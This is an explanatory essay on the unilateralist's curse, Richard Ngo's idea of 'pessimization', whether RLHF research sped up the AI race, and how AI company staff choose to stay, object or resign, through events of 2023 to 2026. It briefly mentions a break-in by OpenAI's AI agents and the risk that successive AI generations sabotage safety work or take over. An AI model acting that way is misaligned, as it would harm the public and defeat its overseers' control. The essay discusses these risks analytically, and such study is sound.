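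One commenter on the post worried that if most people take their opinion from the same guru, a majority is really a single opinion, and that pressure to conform would remove the independent thinking that makes a majority worth following. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Another replied that machine guns would have arrived slightly later without their inventor, but that some inventions could now end human history. A long record of bold acts that worked out well is weak evidence about acts that could do that, because nobody would be left to record the failure.

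Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society often manages the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Most new businesses fail, yet the economy benefits from people who try ideas that most others consider worthless. International negotiations also make countries share their estimates before one of them acts.

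Armstrong sees three exceptions: small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. Research that makes flu viruses more dangerous carries a small chance of extreme harm, which the usual safety reviews weren't designed to handle. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, because governments in the 1920s had little ability to catch its harms. He put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories. A decade later, no institutions existed to slow AI companies down, and the companies were asking for them. His exceptions therefore now apply to much of the work this debate is about.

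### When the curse bites

The problem arises only when people broadly share an aim and at least two of them can act without the others' consent. The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives much the same two conditions. The AI safety community meets the first condition better than most groups because many of its members joined for similar moral reasons.

The race between AI companies fits the curse less exactly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to developers who each hurry to build AGI first because they think only they would do it safely. But Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an act doesn't depend on who performs it, while these developers believe it matters who builds AGI. They also stand to make a great deal of money. Something like the curse still applies, since the developer that most overestimates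 its own safety measures has the strongest moral motive to go first.

People must also be uncertain enough to disagree about whether the act is good. If the value in the model is −3, almost never will any of five people act, because that person would have to overestimate the value by more than three times the typical error. If it is −0.1, somebody nearly always acts but does little damage. The expected loss is greatest when the harm is about as large as the typical error, and in existential risk work both the harm and the error can be enormous.

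The curse matters most when nobody can undo the act or stop it later, as when someone publishes a method for making a virus. One team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its work, although other researchers might have refrained. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the curse, and pointed to the danger if even one scientist in 100 pursues research that should be left alone. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 1 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent.

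Someone with a similar result should find out whether others have had the same opportunity and declined it. If several competent teams considered publishing and chose not to, that is a good reason to reconsider. If nobody else has thought of the idea, their silence isn't evidence about whether it is dangerous, and the next step is to ask a few trusted people before telling everyone.

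## When work meant to reduce a danger increases it

A vote can prevent the unilateralist's curse, but it won't help if most voters are making the same mistake. Richard Ngo thinks people in AI safety made such a mistake. People who feared advanced AI helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT and helped found or lead OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are now racing to build more powerful systems.

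Ngo calls it pessimization when people bring about the opposite of their stated goal. An anti-smoking campaign that makes teenagers want to smoke has pessimized, while one that persuades nobody is an ordinary failure, because it leaves the world much as it was. The term covers any effort that pushes in the wrong direction, even if the result isn't the worst one possible.

### Direct, indirect and perverse pessimization

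Ngo divides pessimization into three types. In direct pessimization, an enemy chooses what to do because it will hurt you. An air force does this when it bombs civilians to break a country's will to fight, but not when it bombs an arms factory and kills people nearby as a side effect. Revenge, cruelty and the wish to make threats believable can all lead to direct pessimization, which often starts a cycle of retaliation.

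In indirect pessimization, your warnings or tools help other people do the opposite of what you want, even though those people have nothing against you. One of Ngo's examples is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Campaigning against mirror life because it might destroy the world may give someone the idea of creating it. Warnings are most likely to backfire this way when they give people little to do about the danger, because those who want to act will find other uses for what they have learned.

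A protective tool can increase the danger it was built to reduce. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact this century is one in a million. Engineers build a system that can deflect any asteroid, but there is a one-in-100,000 chance that someone will use it to steer one towards Earth. The system has made a catastrophic impact ten times as likely.

Even a sound argument can create opponents. Someone who hears that universities make people more progressive, and doesn't want that, has a reason to oppose universities. Similarly, telling a government that advanced AI will bring enormous power gives it a reason both to regulate the technology and to build it first.

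In perverse pessimization, a group works against its own stated aim. Its members may owe their jobs, friendships and reputations to the problem they are trying to solve, so they resist solutions, especially ones from outsiders. Powerful members may also break the group's rules to show that they can, until others learn that objecting is dangerous. As an example of resisting a solution, Ngo cites the environmental movement's opposition to nuclear power, which produces little carbon. But many environmentalists sincerely worried about accidents and radioactive waste, so the example doesn't clearly show a movement protecting its own existence.

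### Is this just ordinary failure?

The essay *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* explains the same cases without a new concept. Activists go where things are already going badly, so they will be close by when things get worse. They may have lost to stronger forces, or made an honest mistake in a field where mistakes do serious harm, or opportunists may have used their cause for their own ends. The Bolsheviks fought a tyrannical ruling class in a country that tended to produce one, misunderstood economics, and gave Stalin a popular ideology to exploit.

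The essay also argues that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that make no mistakes. Suppose a group trying to stop an oil refinery on a wetland can get help from neighbours who simply dislike noise and may later oppose a solar farm. If the group can't win without them, accepting their help may be reasonable despite the later harm. It is fairer to compare a movement with whoever would have taken its place. For AI safety, in the essay's view, that would have been futurists who were optimistic about AI and hardly noticed the danger.

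Ngo accepted much of this. He agreed that people could use the word to demoralise anyone who tries something hard and fails, and said it shouldn't be used to tell people directly what to do. He is trying to describe the mechanisms more precisely, and said failing to do so should count as "a significant strike against the concept".

The indirect type comes closest to passing that test because it yields a prediction that a warning with no remedy, or a tool that works equally well for attack and defence, is likely to help the wrong people. The perverse type is much harder to establish, since an outsider has to show that a group's members were protecting themselves and hadn't just made a mistake.

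People also disagree about what counts as pessimization. A commenter on *What just happened?*, Ngo's history of the three companies, thought it should mean leaving a goal worse off than if you had done nothing. Others compared what AI safety researchers did with what they could easily have done, such as refusing to work on capabilities. Suppose that when AI reaches today's level, alignment research scores 15. At that level, it would have scored 10 if nobody had worried about AI, and 25 if the people who worried had worked only on alignment. The field then raised the score by 5 but fell 10 short of what it could have reached, so both sides can be right.

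Ngo complains that the field mostly advanced capabilities, although its stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of the case turns on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It is useful when nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good, but people can recognise a good one. Developers usually apply it to a language model in five steps:

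1. They train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It learns a great deal, but it tends to continue a request instead of answering it.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them.
4. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score.
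5. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores usually have a simple meaning:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B)).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. With a two-point gap, it predicts 88 per cent. In the last step, developers usually penalise the model they are training for moving too far from its starting version, because otherwise it may produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

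Alignment researchers worked on RLHF because it makes a model do more of what people want. This also makes the model easier to sell. RLHF's main weakness as a safety method is that it rewards answers that look good to the raters. If the raters can't tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, they will reward both.

Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he expected this weakness and wanted to find ways around it. He planned to move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for example by debating each other in front of a human. These methods also train a model on expensive human judgements, so he thought researchers should get the simple version working first.

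### What the three companies built

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. His first RLHF project taught AI systems simple behaviours in toy environments, and colleagues then applied the method to language models. Meanwhile, his manager, Dario Amodei, pushed OpenAI to train much larger models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

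By 2021 John Schulman, who later signed "Pacing the Frontier", was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, roughly because being able to look things up would make a model more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

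DeepMind had a safety-minded founder in Shane Legg, who had given talks about the risks of AGI before he co-founded the company. Its leading scientists expected progress to come from agents that learned in virtual worlds, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, this changed when Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, joined DeepMind and told his colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented as a way to improve alignment. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted that RLHF would work, but concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

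Ngo recalls colleagues arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning. He doubts their sincerity, because safety researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to language models. But someone could sincerely hold that view and still add reinforcement learning, since a model that mostly imitates human writing and gets a little reinforcement learning may still be safer than an agent that learns everything by pursuing rewards. Sam Marks of Anthropic also thinks language models have been a safer kind of AI than the alternatives.

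Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that earlier researchers had lacked capable, general-purpose AI to study, and that it was now time to work on alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd, because Anthropic had to build the assistant, the forerunner of Claude, before it could align it. He does credit the company with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Amodei has said Anthropic held it back to avoid speeding up the race, though one of Ngo's readers wanted to hear this from somebody with less at stake.

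Published papers and interviews from the time show what these researchers built and how they defended it in public. Ngo's account of how people justified WebGPT inside OpenAI relies on his and his colleagues' memories. Another researcher who was there remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was bad, which supports Ngo's account.

Ngo's judgements about motives are less reliable. He originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. Readers replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, which he had inferred from the paper coming out under Amodei's leadership.

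### Christiano's defence

Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, published his defence of RLHF research eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that it is hard to interest people in a subtle flaw in RLHF when nobody has used RLHF or seen the flaw. He said researchers who build a simple method like RLHF can test their predictions about how it will fail and learn how to make complicated methods work. In his view, a field that avoided everything commercially useful would have little engineering experience when it needed some. He also rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

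Marks makes a similar point about experiments. If researchers try debate without trying RLHF first, they won't know whether a good result came from the debate or just from the human ratings.

Christiano guessed that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

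In a comment on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the harm was much greater. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought that by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. That was 2 to 5 per cent of the $200 billion to $500 billion he thought was invested each year. Christiano replied that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI.

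Both men were guessing in early 2023, before most of the AI spending that followed. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT caused even a modest part of that boom, it probably sped up AI by more than Christiano thought.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano thought OpenAI could have done almost as well by training the model to imitate good conversations. The best comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which the newer model was only modestly better. OpenAI may also have changed other things, including the data.

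Ngo relies on a more dramatic result. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. Ngo says the larger model had been given supervised fine-tuning too. Otherwise, the comparison would measure the combined effect of both kinds of training, not how much better RLHF is than imitation. The researcher Beth Barnes also warned that the smaller model had learned to please those particular raters, and Ngo conceded that this might shrink the effect a lot.

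Both sides could also point to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft launched in its search engine Bing in February 2023. Sydney was often hostile and bizarre, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. But another commenter thought Microsoft had done the simpler training badly, since Sydney repeated itself far more than other models without RLHF.

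Christiano's strongest reply to the charge that he sped up AI is that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. But then somebody else would also have provided most of its safety benefits. When a critic said that this made his work neutral at best, Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a great deal. Developing RLHF sooner brings forward the harm as well as the benefits, so his defence depends on having put the extra time to use.

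He had expected the more advanced methods meant to follow RLHF to start working on fairly small models, but he says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of that research didn't work well until models were much larger. He considers this the most persuasive argument against his work, because he could have let others develop RLHF and spent those years on something else. Ngo thinks the promised next step has still hardly arrived.

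The work may still have been a reasonable bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long criticised Christiano's approach, praised one of the early papers for measuring how far developers could push the reward model before the results got worse. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo moved slightly towards the view that the work was sensible at the time and looks bad only in hindsight.

### The overhang argument

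Christiano also applied the overhang argument to RLHF. The argument is that holding AI back now leads to a sharper jump later. He thought that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then spend heavily once they realised their mistake. He would prefer the first AI systems able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train, not $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to expand quickly.

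The hoped-for benefit is more time in the most dangerous stage, when Christiano expects researchers to do most of their useful safety work. In this invented example, a year of research during the dangerous stage is worth five earlier years:

| | Dangerous stage begins | Dangerous stage ends | Value of all research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Year 8 | Year 11 | 8 + 5 × 3 = 23 |
| Push ahead, with the same chip supply | Year 4 | Year 10 | 4 + 5 × 6 = 34 |
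| Push ahead, and success pays for more chips | Year 4 | Year 6 | 4 + 5 × 2 = 14 |

Pushing ahead is better if the chip supply stays the same, even if a year in the dangerous stage is worth only 1.5 times as much as an earlier year. But if early success pays for more chips, holding back is better no matter how much a year in the dangerous stage is worth.

Events since 2022 look more like the bottom row. ChatGPT helped draw an enormous amount of money into AI, much of which paid for chips and data centres. One of the argument's defenders replied that chip factories were already at capacity, so more money couldn't quickly buy much more hardware. But a reader who once found the argument extremely convincing now doubts that a four-year delay would have made later progress much faster. Marks, who defends Christiano's work on RLHF, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

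Ngo adds that many people who worried about overhangs now expect AI to speed up its own research without more chips. If they are right, he says, a limited chip supply won't provide the extra time they were counting on. A defender replied that even this process would be slower with fewer chips. That is fair, but AI may reach that stage just as investment in chips is growing fastest, which would be close to the worst time.

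The argument is hard to refute from inside the field because each person is usually responsible for only one part of AI progress and can assume that some other limit will hold. Ngo has met people in AI safety who wanted to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding, visas for AI researchers and even a European AI project. Any one of them might have been right, but if they all succeed, few limits will be left. However fast progress turns out to be, the argument's defenders can also imagine a sharper jump that the earlier work prevented.

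### "Someone else will do it"

People also often excuse speeding up AI by saying that someone else would soon do the same. There is good evidence that AI would have advanced a long way without the AI safety community. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Alec Radford of OpenAI then showed how much a transformer could learn by predicting text. Christiano pointed out that neither advance had anything to do with alignment.

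The evidence is weaker for the chatbots of 2022. Irving's team at DeepMind built Sparrow, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude, so two other companies could have launched something like ChatGPT. But people worried about AI helped build both chatbots. Habryka said he would find the evidence more convincing if companies with no links to Christiano had set up their own RLHF teams.

Like Newton and Leibniz, the companies can each have had little counterfactual impact on something that depended on them as a group. Suppose another developer would have launched a popular chatbot two months later if one of the three had held back, but two years later if all three had. Each company can truthfully say it brought the launch forward by at most two months, even though together they brought it forward by two years.

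By the same reasoning, two very different estimates could both be right. Christiano thinks he brought powerful AI forward by days, while one of Ngo's critics thinks the whole AI safety community brought it forward by at most two to four years.

People inside a company also have trouble testing the excuse that rivals were close behind. ChatGPT was one of the main reasons Google and Microsoft rushed out chatbots in early 2023, but someone who had worked on it could easily have taken the rush as proof that rivals had been close all along. The best evidence would be what rivals would have done if OpenAI had waited, which nobody can observe.

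Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is the closest thing to a test of the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, and the result is discouraging. OpenAI launched ChatGPT and gained most of the early users. This supports the excuse for a company in Anthropic's position, but it counts against OpenAI using it, because at least one rival that could have launched first had chosen not to.

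### Simpler explanations for the race

One of Ngo's critics thinks the field advanced capabilities mainly because that was easier than advancing alignment. In 2018 a researcher could make a weak model more useful and measure the improvement within weeks, but nobody could similarly test whether a method would control a system far smarter than people. If capabilities work is three times as productive, even sincere people who divide their time evenly will advance capabilities three times as much as alignment. This imbalance was foreseeable, so it was a reason to be careful with projects that advanced both.

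The same critic thinks talk of powerful AI was bound to attract competitors. It gives people who believe AI could transform the world, but doubt that it is dangerous, a strong reason to build it. Others will accept the danger and decide that they should be in charge. This is what Ngo calls indirect pessimization, but the people giving the warning had no obvious way to avoid it. If they had kept quiet, companies would still have discovered what AI could do, perhaps a few years later, and fewer people would have been ready to make it safe.

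Some people think a safety-minded company near the front of AI development does enough good to justify a faster race. One commenter imagined that everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the industry for 15 years. In that scenario, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on more slowly. Safety campaigners would be complete outsiders, with no warnings from company leaders to quote and few people inside the companies to act on what they learned. The September 2026 statements in favour of slower development fit this view, since the people who made them run the companies that would have to slow down. Ngo answers that Amodei's early push for larger models at OpenAI helped create the race he now says Anthropic must win.

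Some invented numbers show what the bet requires. Suppose that founding the company speeds up the race and raises the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. If the company is ahead at the decisive moment and has kept its principles, it lowers the risk by five points. If it is certain to keep its principles, it needs a 40 per cent chance of being ahead to break even. If there is a one-in-five chance that money and competition will have led it to abandon them by then, it needs a 50 per cent chance. The founders have to estimate both chances, and they have strong motives to be optimistic about them.

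### When to expect a backfire

Even if Christiano is right about RLHF, the history gives some practical warning signs. Work meant to reduce a danger is more likely to increase it when:

- people with other aims can use the results immediately, and have more money to do so;
- most of the safety benefit depends on a later step that may not work;
- the plan relies on some limit, such as the supply of chips, that its own success would weaken;
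- the rivals who would supposedly do the work anyway are making the same excuse;
- a warning makes a technology sound powerful without giving people a safe way to respond;
- nobody has decided what evidence would make them stop.

Several of these problems apply to the current effort to have AI systems do alignment research. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard for this, and objects that as models get better at alignment research, they will also get better at capabilities research. The company can use their skill at capabilities research immediately, while the main safety benefit comes only if the models help make their successors safe.

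Marks says that for the plan to work, each generation of AI must fail to take over, must not sabotage the safety work, and must be capable enough to help make the next generation safe. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of meeting these conditions, the chance that ten in a row will do so is about 60 per cent. Ngo replies that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close an AI system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed.

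A company that follows this plan could at least decide in advance what would make it pause. One possible trigger is a model that speeds up capabilities research much more than alignment research. The company would need to measure both and let outsiders check the results.

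## Joining, staying, speaking out or resigning at an AI company

A company that promises to pause if certain warning signs appear still relies on its staff to notice them and tell someone. Employees who think their company is acting recklessly can keep quiet, raise objections with their managers, speak publicly or resign. People outside the company have to decide whether to join.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and voice means trying to change it by complaining. Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people to complain. Suppose nine people decide by majority whether to delay a new AI model, and five want to delay it. If one of the five resigns in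 protest and the company appoints someone who disagrees, the vote becomes five to four for releasing the model without delay.

Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave a public good or public harm. Parents can move their child to a private school, but they still live among people who went to the public schools. Similarly, a researcher who quits an AI company stops contributing to the risk but remains exposed to it, and so has a reason to keep complaining from outside.

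| Option | One person's choice matters more if | What can cancel or reverse the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Join | the runner-up would be much less careful, or the post has real authority | the work mostly speeds the company up, or the job changes the person's views |
| Stay silent | they do useful safety work that a dispute would end | managers and outsiders take silence for agreement |
| Object inside | they know something the decision-makers don't, and colleagues support them | managers sideline them, and nobody outside hears of the objection |
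| Speak publicly | they reveal or confirm facts that others can check | they lose access, or the company restricts contact with outsiders |
| Resign | others take up the complaint, or the company can't easily replace them | the company hires someone with fewer doubts |

### OpenAI's board and its staff, 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. A majority needed all four votes, so each was pivotal. The board reinstated Altman five days later, after more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed it. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

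The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. Its only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, which gave employees little reason to take its side. Many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares fell through.

More than 90 per cent of the staff signed, so no single signature mattered, and an employee who agreed with the board might have annoyed everyone else by refusing. The threat to leave worked because hundreds of people made it together and had somewhere else to go. No group of similar size had promised to leave if Altman returned. Nobody knows how many would have left, because the board gave way before they had to choose.

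### Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed, so anyone who signed helped hide it from the next person, and outsiders could mistake their silence for satisfaction. Kokotajlo refused to sign and stayed free to talk about it. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. This is the clearest change to follow from any of the individual departures. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited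 the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

The effect on safety is much less certain. Kokotajlo told Fortune that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's work on controlling superintelligent systems, also left that spring. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI tried to address the resulting concerns by forming a Safety and Security Committee, which included many of the company's existing directors. OpenAI announced the committee on the same day it said it had begun training its next leading model.

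In June 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the situation to earlier events at Meta, Google and Twitter, which hired idealistic people to build safeguards, then gradually lost interest and cut their funding. When some of these employees spoke out, their company dissolved their team in a reorganisation. If AI companies follow the same pattern, employees who speak out to defend their team can speed up its loss.

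### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Jacob Coxon had researched the training of AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he resigned, gave up his equity and wrote on social media that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". Shortly before, Richard Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of AI.

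Coxon's resignation probably did almost nothing to slow Anthropic down, because the company could easily replace a researcher who had been there for four months. It mattered because two people still working at Anthropic responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Sam Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their responses made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as someone with a grudge, and his post had given them an occasion to speak.

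The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days, and that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same legislation. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that such extreme predictions usually undermine the people who make them. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, writes that President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

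The heads of the leading AI companies also called for slower development that week, but OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in by its agents and the employees' letter on pacing had come first. Coxon may have brought forward calls that were already likely. His timing helped, and he had probably also approached *The Wall Street Journal* beforehand, since it covered his resignation the day he announced it. Someone who resigned on impulse and only then looked for a journalist would probably get far less attention.

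He also remained involved afterwards. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the city council had asked him to testify in October, as members considered a package of AI bills.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In the same week, by contrast, Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, announced that he was joining the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and would sit on its Safety and Security Committee (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He thought AI companies might soon automate their own research and lose control of the results, and put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. In his view the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable, but he was joining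 because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

OpenAI has agreed with California's attorney general that the committee Christiano sits on can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. But he is only one member, and the power to halt a release may come too late if the danger arises during training or internal use. Formal authority may also not be enough, as it wasn't for the directors who removed Altman. Christiano's impact depends on how his votes differ from those of whoever would otherwise have had the seat, and on whether the company obeys the committee when doing so is expensive.

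Ngo objected strongly to the appointment, saying that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with less integrity. He saw the appointment as a commitment not to discuss honestly what AI companies were doing, and thought the field's most important lesson was how those companies had captured it. He gave up his membership at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, because Christiano had so much influence there.

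Christiano's record gave Ngo some reason for concern. When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he signed the standard agreement that Kokotajlo later refused, and he didn't discuss it publicly until readers of his announcement asked. But he has spoken out about the danger since joining. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that in November Christiano said of the companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". His estimate of the risk also seems to have risen, though his earlier and later figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

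That counts against the idea that a director must stop sounding the alarm. It is weaker evidence about Ngo's main worry, because criticising the whole industry is easier than criticising the company whose board you sit on. Another view is that some people should say less in public so they can influence a powerful institution, while others stay outside and speak freely. This could work well, as long as outsiders don't take an insider's silence as reassurance.

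### The dismissals of October 2026

Within weeks OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

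The researchers gave a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak's managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

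Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to do a safety job, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge, outsiders would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. In an earlier dispute of the same kind, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner received an official warning after he shared a memo about weak security with the board, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later fired him, accusing him of leaking information.

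OpenAI lost three people who worked on safety. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, at least some of them had been involved in investigating the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. The researchers also worried that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Outsiders can't measure that fear, but even a moderate increase in it could make problems much less likely to be reported. Suppose five employees notice the same problem and each has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 97 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 20 per cent, the chance of any report falls to 67 per cent. If only two people have noticed, it falls from 75 to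 36 per cent.

The researchers addressed their letter to several of OpenAI's oversight groups, including Christiano's committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Christiano could therefore ask for the evidence that outsiders lacked. But if a director settles such a dispute privately, other employees may not learn that it is safe to speak out.

### Objecting without leaving

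After Coxon's resignation, some people in AI safety suggested that employees protest instead by staying, refusing harmful work and making the company decide whether to fire them. Employees who do this keep their access and their colleagues' attention. A company that fires a respected researcher for acting on conscience may also lose the trust of its other staff.

But the company doesn't have to fire an objector outright. It can give them a harmless job and wait for a mistake that makes a dismissal look reasonable. Much of the work is also hard to classify, since a safety project may help to sell the next model. Outsiders can't easily check that an employee is refusing particular tasks, as they can with a resignation. One researcher said he had decided before his first day at OpenAI not to work on capabilities, and had managed it. He thought his existing reputation and an unusually relaxed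 manager had helped.

Speaking publicly while employed raises similar problems. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that employees who tell journalists the AI race is insane would lose permission to give interviews. He worries more that senior managers would see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them about particular decisions. Nate Soares replied that companies use alignment research to justify taking the risk. If a company won't let its researchers call the situation crazy, he thinks those researchers are helping to mislead the public and should probably leave.

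Ngo used to agree with Nanda but now agrees with Soares. He suggests looking for things to say that would clearly be unjust grounds for firing someone, so that even punishment would help the cause. But as the October dismissals show, the company can give another reason, such as a breach of confidentiality, and the public may never be able to tell whether the punishment was unjust.

Nanda had also said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees publicly asked for every AI company, including their own, to stop. More than a thousand signed the letter on pacing, but they asked for much less, so he may still be right. Judging by how many signed, many employees seem willing to speak out if the request is moderate and enough colleagues join them.

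### Credit for restraint

In *What just happened?*, Ngo names Kokotajlo as one of the few clear examples of integrity in the field. A member of ACS, a research group that studies multi-agent systems and got almost no credit for keeping its ideas about language models to itself, replied that an even more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI. Hardly anyone would then have heard of him. People listened to his warnings partly because he used to work there, and the same is true of Ngo.

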